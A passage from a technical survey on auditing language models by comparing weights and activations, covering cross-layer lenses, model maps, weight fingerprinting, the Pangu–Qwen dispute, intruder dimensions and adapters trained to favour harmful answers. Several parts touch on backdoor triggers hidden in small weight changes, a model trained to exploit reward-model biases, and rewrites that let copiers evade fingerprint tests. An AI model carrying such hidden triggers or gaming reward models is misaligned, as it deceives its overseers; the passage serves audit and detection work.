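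The evidence that the change is concentrated toward the later depths is stronger than the evidence for how concentrated it is. Measured by CKA, the last of the seven depths accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and essentially all of it in OPT 125M, compared with 47% in Pythia 160M and 41% in BERT-base. A few high-variance directions could keep CKA close to 1 at the earlier depths and make the change look more concentrated than it was. CKA is also inflated when measured with 290 inputs and at least 768 coordinates, as it was here.

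These runs didn't include instruction tuning or training on human preferences, and nobody had planted a hidden behaviour in the models. The results don't show that the last layer is the best place for an auditor to look. The Activation Difference Lens and most of the crosscoders described earlier found readable changes in the middle layers, where the total change may be much smaller.

### The same output directions in many layers

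One can also compare layers by their weight changes alone. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, do this for LoRA adapters, using the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection. Both write to the residual stream, so it is possible to compare their output directions between layers and with each other. For matrices a and b, the team takes the m strongest output directions of each as the columns of U_a and U_b, and computes

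overlap = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖²_F / m

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. Two random sets of four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 4/4,096, or 0.001.

Tian and colleagues' heat maps for a rank-16 Qwen3-8B adapter trained on general instructions show that its four strongest directions overlap strongly from layer to layer. Within each layer, the attention and MLP matrices also share output directions much more than expected by chance. The team concludes that adapters write to a small, stable part of the residual stream, and that training finds these directions fairly reliably.

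Some of this similarity between layers may have a simpler explanation. In the one-example case from Zhong and Raghunathan, the output direction of a weight change is the sum of the gradients at the matrix's output. Because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, part of the gradient passes back through all the layers unchanged. Different layers would then receive similar corrections whatever the training data was about. An auditor who finds the same direction in 20 layers therefore can't count it as 20 independent pieces of evidence for a concept.

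Tian and colleagues also found that the singular values are a poor measure of how useful each direction is. They kept an adapter's directions fixed and rescaled the singular values according to how strongly each one affected the loss on 128 examples. In the best case, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of common sense from 74.0% to 78.4%. But the same procedure reduced Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test from 59.0% to 17.3%, while rescaling random singular values resulted in a score of 59.7%.

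### Does a concept keep its direction from layer to layer?

The same output direction may mean different things in layers 10 and 20. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that this could happen because only the last layers have to match the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. An earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Lindsey and colleagues had found that most features drift in this way, and several other studies reported the same.

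The logit lens ignores this possibility. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, instead measures what the later layers do with a direction. A small change to the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and token t causes some change in the final residual stream at that token and the ones after it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The lens averages it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

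J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's output matrix and norm is its final normalisation. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose a layer stores "France" along (1, 0), the later layers on average turn a change along (1, 0) into one along (0, 1), and the output matrix reads "France" from (0, 1). The logit lens would give "France" a score of 0 at that layer. The Jacobian lens would find the word because it first converts (1, 0) into (0, 1).

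Averaging over many prompts lets the lens find words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than the activation's effect in one context. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The study also compared a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. After the training, words for the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message.

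The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the original lens can only identify concepts that are a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions with very erratic gradients, which the original lens weights the same as the others. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each, mostly discarding the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer.

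The Jacobian lens also gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. *J-CoT* (2026) uses these directions to move information between layers. It describes an activation at one layer as a combination of token directions, then rebuilds it at another layer using the same tokens in the same amounts, but with the second layer's directions. The two layers therefore don't need to share coordinates.

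Such a translation may often be unnecessary for neurons' output vectors. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and checking the effect. They describe the neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis, meaning that a given direction has about the same effect wherever a neuron adds it.

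This seems to contradict the earlier evidence of drift, but both could be true, because the earlier studies mostly examined the directions in which concepts appear, while Shone and Dunlap examined the effects of what neurons write. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes (1, 0) whenever the text is about France, and a neuron in layer 10 adds (0, 1) on the same texts. The direction that best identifies France in the activations then rotates 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A dictionary trained on the activations would show this as drift, even if adding (1, 0) had the same effect at both layers.

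The logit lens's poor readings in early layers also limit how far the basis can be fixed, since the lens would work at every layer if they all used exactly the same coordinates as the final one. The middle layers may largely share coordinates with one another but not with the first or last few layers. In the Anthropic study, the lens showed a similar pattern, with abstract concepts in the middle layers giving way to the next predicted token near the end.

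If the fixed basis holds up, auditors can compare the output directions of weight changes across much of a model, as Tian and colleagues do, and treat a match as more than an accident of the coordinates. They would still need to be careful when moving a probe between layers, because a probe reads the whole activation, including what other layers have added.

### Mapping models and layers by their predictions

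None of these comparisons measures how much the models' predictions differ. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) measures this directly and places 1,018 models on a single map. Each model assigns a probability to each of the same 10,000 texts, which are mostly about a thousand characters long. The logarithms of these probabilities are the model's 10,000 coordinates on the map.

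The distance between two models comes from how much the difference in their scores varies from text to text:

2 · KL(p, q) ≈ variance over texts x of [log p(x) − log q(x)]

If model p's scores differ from q's by 3, 0 and −3 on three texts, the variance is 6 and the estimated KL divergence is 3. If p's scores were lower than q's by the same amount on every text, the estimate would be 0. The approximation assumes that both models are reasonably close to the distribution the texts came from. Each model only has to score the texts once, so adding a new model doesn't require running the others again.

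The researchers then reduce the coordinates to two dimensions and plot them. Models from the same family tend to cluster, but so do models with similar specialities. For example, the nearest neighbour of Google's coding model CodeGemma 2B was a coding model from DeepSeek rather than another Gemma model.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures the distances and adds individual layers to the map. It places each layer by using the logit lens to get predictions as if the network ended there. The table gives typical values, mostly medians. Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

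| Comparison | Divergence, bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| Small models trained from different random starts | about 0.1 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| A model before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |
| Adjacent layers of the same model | 3.0 |

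Quantisation moved predictions about as far as fine-tuning did, although the two were measured on different sets of models. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of a shift alone whether a model has learned something new. The direction may be more informative, since 8-bit quantisation shifted the predictions of eight Llama 2 models in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

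Much of the measured difference between adjacent layers may come from the logit lens. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that neighbouring layers of one model differ more than two unrelated models do. Kishino and colleagues warn that the logit lens gives noisy readings in early layers, and suggest the tuned lens, which trains a separate correction for each layer. Even so, models of the same type follow similar paths through their layers.

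The original map also uses ordinary documents, so a change that affects only a model's replies to users may hardly move the model on the map. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) addresses this by scoring a response y to a prompt x. One map uses log p(y | x). A second subtracts log p(y), the score of the response without the prompt, to measure how much the prompt helps the model predict the response. The second map tends to show more clearly which models were trained on data like the test prompts and responses.

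## Can a model's origin be recognised from its weights?

Almost every method described so far needs the right base model, but an auditor can't always rely on a model's label to find it, as Altaf's mismatched pair of OLMo 2 models shows. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, developers don't have to name a model's parent, and nobody checks the name if they do. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Lineage also matters commercially, because a company may build its model on a competitor's and then claim to have trained it from scratch.

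A weight fingerprint is a summary of a model's weights that should be similar for a model and its descendants but different for models trained separately.

### What a fingerprint has to survive

The simplest fingerprint is the full list of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model easy to recognise by it. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had built on it. The cosine similarity between the complete sets of weights was above 0.99 for all ten, and below 0.02 for four separately trained models of the same size. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty on similarity to the original, its benchmark scores soon fell to the level of guessing.

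A developer who wants to hide a copy doesn't have to train it at all, though. They can rewrite the weights so that the numbers change but the function stays the same. Zeng and colleagues describe several such rewrites, in which P is a matrix that reorders a list, and C and D are invertible matrices:

| Rewrite | New weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the MLP's neurons | PW₁, Pb₁, W₂Pᵀ | The neurons' contributions add up to the same total in any order |
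| Change coordinates for queries and keys | CW_Q, (C⁻¹)ᵀW_K | Attention uses only the dot products of queries and keys |
| Change coordinates for values | DW_V, W_O D⁻¹ | D⁻¹ undoes D |
| Reorder the residual stream | Every matrix that reads from or writes to it | All the layers use the same new order |

If two neurons have output weights 5 and 1, swapping them turns (5, 1) into (1, 5), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is 10/26, or 0.38. Shuffling thousands of neurons brings it close to 0. A good fingerprint must not change when neurons are reordered, and it should also remain recognisable after long further training, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantisation. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, is harder still to handle because the result has more than one parent.

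### HuRef's pictures of dogs

Zeng and colleagues dealt with the rewrites by multiplying matrices together so that the changes cancel. Let X be a table with the embeddings (initial vectors) of some rare tokens, one per row. For each of the last two layers, HuRef computes

X W_Qᵀ W_K Xᵀ, X W_O W_V Xᵀ and X W₂ W₁ Xᵀ

In the last product, for instance, reordering the neurons gives W₂PᵀPW₁, which equals W₂W₁ because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The change to X from reordering the residual stream also cancels. Rare tokens are used because further training changes their embeddings least.

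Across 28 separately trained models, the average cosine similarity of these products was 0.004. Zeng and colleagues then took 51 models derived from 18 bases and correctly identified the base of every one by choosing the base with the highest score.

They also turned the products into pictures. A small network converts them into a vector, and an image generator trained on photographs of dogs turns the vector into a picture of a dog. Models with the same base get very similar dogs, while unrelated models get dogs of different breeds and colours. A company can publish the picture without revealing its weights, and anyone can compare two pictures by eye. The company can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets others check that the picture came from the weights the company committed to, without seeing those weights.

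The dog pictures don't show the numerical score. BiLLa scored 0.83 against its base model, LLaMA-7B, and Alpaca scored more than 0.99, but someone looking at two similar dogs can't tell a 0.83 match from a 0.99 match, or know how often unrelated models produce dogs that look alike. In a test, human judges were right 94.74% of the time. For closer comparisons, Zeng and colleagues suggest that companies also publish the score, with its own proof.

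HuRef's list of rewrites is incomplete. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes others that evade HuRef's test. HuRef's formulas also leave out the normalisation step before each block, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. A copier could double one of those numbers and halve the weights applied to that coordinate, which would change HuRef's products but not the model's output. Unlike HuRef, *Independence Tests* gives an exact p-value, which is the chance that two independently trained models would match at least as strongly. The p-value depends on assumptions about how the models were trained.

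*AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a successor to HuRef by some of the same researchers, first searches for the reordering that best aligns two models and then compares their weight matrices using CKA. It made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs.

### Comparing curves of standard deviations

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a much simpler summary. For each layer ℓ, they take the standard deviation σ_ℓ of all the entries in the query matrix, which measures how widely the entries spread. This gives one number per layer, or a curve over the depth of the model. They normalise the curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that only the shape is left:

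z_ℓ = (σ_ℓ − mean of the σ's) / standard deviation of the σ's

The score for two models is the correlation of their curves, which is the average of z_ℓ(A) · z_ℓ(B) over the layers. The key, value and output matrices are treated the same way. If one model has fewer layers, interpolation stretches its curve to match the other's length.

Suppose model A has four layers, B is a descendant of A, and C is unrelated to both:

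| Layer | A: σ | A: z | B: σ | B: z | C: σ | C: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −1.34 | 0.04 | −1.41 | 0.01 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.45 | 0.06 | −0.47 | 0.02 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.34 |

A and B correlate at 0.95, even though B's values are about twice as large. But A and C also correlate at 0.80, simply because both curves tend to rise with depth. Real models have dozens of layers, which gives more points to compare, but neighbouring layers often have similar values, so a curve with 48 points contains less information than 48 independent measurements.

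Reordering the entries of a matrix doesn't change their standard deviation, so the method is robust to shuffling. It isn't robust to all linear rewrites, although Yoon and colleagues say it is. For example, multiplying one layer's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves the attention scores unchanged but moves a point on both curves.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Yoon and colleagues published their method in a paper that accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its competitor Alibaba. Huawei had released the weights of Pangu, which has 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. A group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper on GitHub on July 4. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen2.5-14B has only one MLP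 per layer, but a developer can "upcycle" such a model by copying its MLPs to make the experts and then training further.

The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, averaging 0.927. Among twelve models from various families, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for the MLP matrices were also very similar. As a check, Yoon and colleagues showed that the curves had stayed similar in several models of known origin, including one that Alibaba had upcycled. Critics also pointed to a notice in Pangu's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

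Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab also said it had followed the standards for referencing open-source code. That would explain the copyright notice, which shows only that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code.

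Zhang (2025) reports in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* that other developers questioned whether standard deviations were enough to establish copying. HonestAGI answered on its project page, *LLM Fingerprint*, that there were "TOO MANY coincidences". It attributed the two models' different vocabularies to a deliberate change, citing comments posted on the project's site. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

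Later work has considerably weakened the statistical argument. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the standard-deviation method to 27 pairs of unrelated models. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, the top of the range Yoon and colleagues had given for most pairs, and five scored higher than the Pangu and Qwen pair.

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Known fine-tuned models and their bases (20 pairs) | 0.997 to 1.000 |
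| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, unrelated | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, unrelated | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, unrelated | 0.931 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, disputed | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 7B, unrelated | 0.492 |

If both teams computed the score the same way, 0.927 is well within the range for unrelated models. It seemed striking in 2025 because of the models it was compared with. But the score doesn't prove that Huawei developed Pangu independently. The known fine-tuned models in the table all kept their original architecture, and Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, so a descendant with a changed architecture and that much training might also score below 0.997. The similarity of the MLP curves needs a separate explanation, and nobody has published MLP curves for a comparable set of unrelated pairs.

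The dispute is unresolved. In July 2025, Zhang reported that Alibaba had not commented. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that no neutral party had been able to recompute the numbers during the dispute. A test that compares the weights themselves, such as AWM, would be more informative than another correlation of curves.

### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues wanted a fingerprint that could also recognise looser relationships. They sorted pairs of models into independent models, models of different sizes from the same series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and models with the same base. They report results on over 110 pairs, but half of these are copies of the others with a little random noise added, so only 57 are distinct.

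Their first measure, Trace, uses the spectral energy of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. As with the standard deviations, this gives one number per layer, and the score is the correlation between two models' curves. Trace averages this score over seven kinds of matrix, four in attention and three in the MLP.

All pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997 on Trace, and no same-series pair scored above 0.930. Earlier methods also separated these two groups perfectly, so Trace is no improvement there. It was better at telling same-series pairs from independent ones. A random same-series pair scores higher than a random independent pair 85% of the time with Trace, compared with 66% for the standard-deviation method. These two groups still overlap considerably. For example, the unrelated models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored 0.62, while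 the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 scored 0.45.

For any one kind of matrix, Trace should give practically the same curve as the earlier method of Yoon and colleagues. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared entries. If the entries average about zero, as they usually do in a language model, the spectral energy is therefore about their standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of entries. Trace's advantage presumably comes from including the MLP matrices.

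Chen and colleagues found that adding a little noise sharply lowered the Trace score for three pairs of models from the same series, although they describe Trace as stable under noise. The score for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, for example, fell from 0.62 to 0.03. Noise that small should hardly change the spectral energy, so there may be a problem with the calculation.

The second measure, subspace alignment, is for models that share a base, for which Trace is always close to 1. It takes the 256 strongest output directions of the same matrix in both models as the columns of U_a and U_b, and computes the singular values of U_aᵀU_b. These are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. For example, two planes that share one direction and are tilted 60 degrees apart have cosines of 1 and 0.5. The measure averages the three smallest cosines for each matrix and then uses only the three worst-aligned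 layers for each kind of matrix, so it is very sensitive to local changes.

| Model, compared with its base | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 5,200 examples | 0.976 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official instruct version | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-4B, official instruct version | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, official instruct version | 0.823 |
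| Qwen2.5-7B, stored with 8 bits per weight | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stored with 4 bits per weight | 0.357 |

More training data rotated the directions further. But storing Qwen2.5-7B with 4 bits per weight, which teaches the model nothing, lowered the score far more than instruction tuning did. An auditor can therefore use subspace alignment to measure how much a model's weights have changed, but not how much it has learned.

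Chen and colleagues also report that different training algorithms leave different patterns in the weights. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, mainly rotated the query matrices, while RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best answers, had more effect on the MLP. These patterns could eventually help an auditor work out how a model was trained, but each comes from a single released model.

### modelDNA and merged models

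Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that anyone can run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes or so. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix. The positions of the blocks depend only on the kind of matrix, the layer and the matrix's size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape at the same places.

The tool then compares the model with 37 well-known base models on four measures: the standard-deviation curves, the normalisation weights and biases, the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, and the largest singular values. A simple statistical model combines these into a probability. If a measure isn't available, the tool fills in the average value for unrelated models, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a match. It reports a match only if the probability is at least 90%. Between 50%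 and 90%, it labels the evidence suggestive and doesn't name a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these limits because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test, with a probability of at least 94% each time. It gave none of the 107 unrelated pairs a probability above 66%. They warn that this means only "no errors at this scale". Even if all the pairs were independent, 107 trials without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

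The tool can mislead even when it abstains. SOLAR-10.7B's developers made it by expanding a known model from 32 layers to 48. The tool reported "no match", with a note that the number of layers differed. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as correct abstention, but someone who read only the verdict would conclude that the model was original.

The most impressive result concerns merged models. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it. Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, the samples are related by the same average. The difficulty is that the parents usually share a base and are almost identical, so many different mixtures fit nearly as well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the shares to add up to 1 and subtract the base's samples x₀ from everything:

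y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Here y is the merged model's sample, the x's are the parents' samples and the β's are the parents' shares. Suppose the base is (10, 10), the parents are (11, 10) and (10, 12), and the merged model is (10.6, 10.8). Subtracting the base gives (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the parents and (0.6, 0.8) for the merged model, so the shares must be 0.6 and 0.4. The parents' original vectors point in almost the same direction, but their differences from the base are perpendicular, which makes the shares easier to identify.

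Monarch-7B's developers published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In NeuralPipe-7B, the mixture changes from layer to layer, and the shares recovered for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool a model's grandparents but not its parent, it assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool did not label that model a merge, but it also did not label Monarch-7B a merge, even though the shares it estimated for Monarch were nearly right. Two of Monarch's parents were very similar, and its merging method had added noise.

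### Recognising a model from its activations

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare activations instead of weights. They run both models on 200 questions with answers and compute CKA between their activations at layer 18. Rotations don't change CKA, so reordering the dimensions of the residual stream doesn't affect the score.

At layer 18, models derived from Llama 2 7B scored 0.997 on average against the original, while unrelated models scored 0.22. Llemma, a derived model trained on about 700 billion more tokens, still scored 0.996. A version pruned to 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.94.

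HuRef did much worse on the heavily trained models, with scores of 0.26 for Code Llama and 0.23 for Llemma. Zhang and colleagues treat scores below 0.5 as low. Most unrelated pairs score near zero, and if all of them did, 0.26 would still be a strong match. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, the unrelated models Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored 0.38 on HuRef, so no single threshold would have classified all these pairs correctly.

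Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 2 7B's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. It was about 80% accurate on models derived from Llama 2 7B, but close to chance on unrelated ones. This suggests that auditors may be able to reuse a base model's probes on models derived from it, though a high CKA score alone doesn't guarantee that the probes will work.

REEF's evidence on merging is weaker. Some developers "merge" models by training one to imitate the predictions of several others. FuseChat was made this way, and REEF appears to recognise three of its source models, with scores of 0.93 to 1.00. But these scores match three from the pruning test to four decimal places, so they may be a copying error. REEF's results also depend on the text used to compare the models. The gap in scores between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 on the questions in the main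 test, but about 0.5 on a collection of toxic statements.

### What a match supports

A strong match is evidence that two models share an ancestor. It doesn't show which came first, because all these scores are symmetric. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base will also match each other. To work out the direction, an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates.

The strength of the evidence depends on which models are compared and how many. The Pangu score looked exceptional against one set of models and ordinary against another. If a method has a false alarm rate of 1% per comparison and an investigator tests 37 possible parents, the risk that at least one matches by chance is 31%, assuming the errors are independent.

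A failed match is weaker evidence, as SOLAR's result shows. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, leaves no link between the two models' weights. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on transcripts from its R1 model, Trace still matched the trained model to its Qwen base with a score of 0.999. An investigator using weights alone could identify Qwen but not R1.

A match also doesn't establish wrongdoing. Many licences allow developers to build on an open model if they give credit and follow the other terms, so an investigator has to read the licence and compare the evidence with what the developer has said publicly. The investigator can't tell from a match how a model behaves, either. The AuditBench models, for example, should all match their shared base, but their hidden behaviours differ.

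## Do models with similar weights behave alike?

Two models with identical weights assign the same probabilities to the next token on every input, so any difference between their replies comes from random sampling. But a fine-tuned model can have almost the same weights as its base model and still answer an important question differently. Two models can also compute the same function even though their weights have a cosine similarity near 0, as happens when someone shuffles a model's neurons.

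Small weight changes can have large effects because a similarity score averages over all the directions in which a matrix acts, while a particular input may involve only a few. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, all equal to 1, and fine-tuning adds the single component 3uvᵀ. The squared entries of the original matrix add up to 1,000, and those of the change add up to 9. If the two are perpendicular as lists of numbers, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is √(1,000/1,009), or 0.996. For an activation perpendicular to v, the output is unchanged. For an activation of length 1 along v, the original output has length 1, and the change adds a vector of length 3. If only a backdoor trigger produces activations with a component along v, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

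### Equal task scores from different weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning can bring a model to the same accuracy on a task. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two methods also produce similar weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older model often used to classify text, on six tasks, and examined versions of Llama 2 7B trained on code or mathematics. They decomposed the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, rather than ΔW, and checked whether each singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix had a match among the original ones.

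After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the strongest singular vectors had a close match in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest had none. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the x's are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold. The team checked the ten strongest vectors in every matrix, added up the intruders across the model, and repeated the count for a wide range of thresholds.

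An intruder can lie within the space that the original vectors cover. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096, and a vector made of equal parts of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. After fine-tuning, the matrix acts strongly along a mixture of directions that it didn't single out before.

The LoRA versions of Llama 2 7B had intruders at ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, and the same was true of a version trained on mathematics with a rank of 2,048, which is closer to full fine-tuning. All the RoBERTa models reached about the same accuracy on their tasks, so their scores did not reflect this difference in structure.

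The difference did show up in how much the models had forgotten. For RoBERTa, the researchers measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of its original training text. Across LoRA runs on one task with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the task. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation with forgetting, measured on unrelated tests, was 0.59.

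To test for a causal link, they found the strongest intruder in each matrix and rescaled it:

W(new) = W(fine-tuned) + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Lowering λ from 1 to 0 gradually removes the intruder. In one Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Scaling down an original singular vector of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting in these models, and performance on the task hardly depends on their full strength.

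Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that a developer choosing between two models with equal test scores should pick the one with fewer intruders, but this works only when both are LoRA models. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, yet it usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. When the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, however, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, and each new task added more intruders.

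Counting intruders may also be too crude. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer with a moderate number of intruders can have a large share of its update in them, and the reverse. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. In interventions matched for size, layers predicted to exceed that threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

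### A subspace shared by hundreds of models

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (December 2025), Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture tend to end up using the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their training data or starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, about 500 vision transformers (which classify images), 50 versions of Llama 3 8B and 177 of GPT-2.

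For each layer, they stacked the matrices from all the models, subtracted an average μ, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They could then approximate the matrix of model m as

W_m ≈ μ + U C_m

where the columns of U are the shared directions and C_m holds that model's own coefficients.

In the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the variation. When the researchers rebuilt the adapters from the leftover directions instead, the adapters performed far worse. They also rebuilt vision transformers from 16 shared directions per layer. Models that had been used to find the shared directions scored 94.1% on average after rebuilding, compared with 94.4% before. Five models that hadn't been used scored 87.8%, compared with 91.3% before.

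Critics accept that the models overlap but dispute that the overlap is universal. In *The universal weight subspace hypothesis*, a Hacker News discussion started by lukeplato (2025), the commenter modeless objected that the "500 Vision Transformers" are all fine-tuned versions of one base model. If so, they started with the same weights, and it would be surprising if they didn't look alike after fine-tuning. The method makes this a serious problem because it subtracts an average for each feature, not the average model. Most of the common base model therefore stays in the data and can produce the common directions by itself.

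Separately trained transformers would be a much harder test, because their neurons and attention heads are in different orders. The procedure assumes that the matrices are already aligned and has no step for matching them up.

Kaushik and colleagues include some networks trained from scratch. For nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, rebuilt models averaged 77.9% on tasks left out of the decomposition, compared with 81.0% for the originals. They also report success with 20 small networks that each generate a single 3D shape. These networks are better evidence than the fine-tuned models. But convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 are known to learn similar edge detectors in their first layer whatever photographs they are trained on, and none of the networks trained from scratch is a language model. The paper also includes a theoretical analysis, which they say "does not prove universality".

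More importantly for an auditor, a shared subspace would be little evidence of similar behaviour even if the hypothesis were right. The 500 Mistral adapters were trained on 500 different tasks, and everything that distinguishes them is in the coefficients C_m or in what the approximation leaves out. If U had a single direction, adapters with coefficients of 1 and −1 would both lie in the subspace but would push the model's activations in opposite directions. Similarly, the adapters for different skills described earlier had an average cosine of 0.88, but the part that identified the skill was in the small part they did not share.

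### Predicting harmful compliance from an adapter's weights

If the shared part of a weight change is a poor guide to behaviour, the part that varies may be a better one. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested this with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using preregistered hypotheses. Most of the trained adapters used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Paul swapped the preferences, so the model learned to favour the answer people had rejected.

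| Category | How Paul made the adapters | Number | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Imitating the answers people preferred | 10 | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO towards the more harmful answer | 8 | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO towards the less helpful answer | 6 | 15.3% |
| Steering-derived | Converting steering vectors into adapters, without training | 10 | no valid result |

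Four more adapters came from an earlier pilot. All the adapters had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices in each of the 28 layers.

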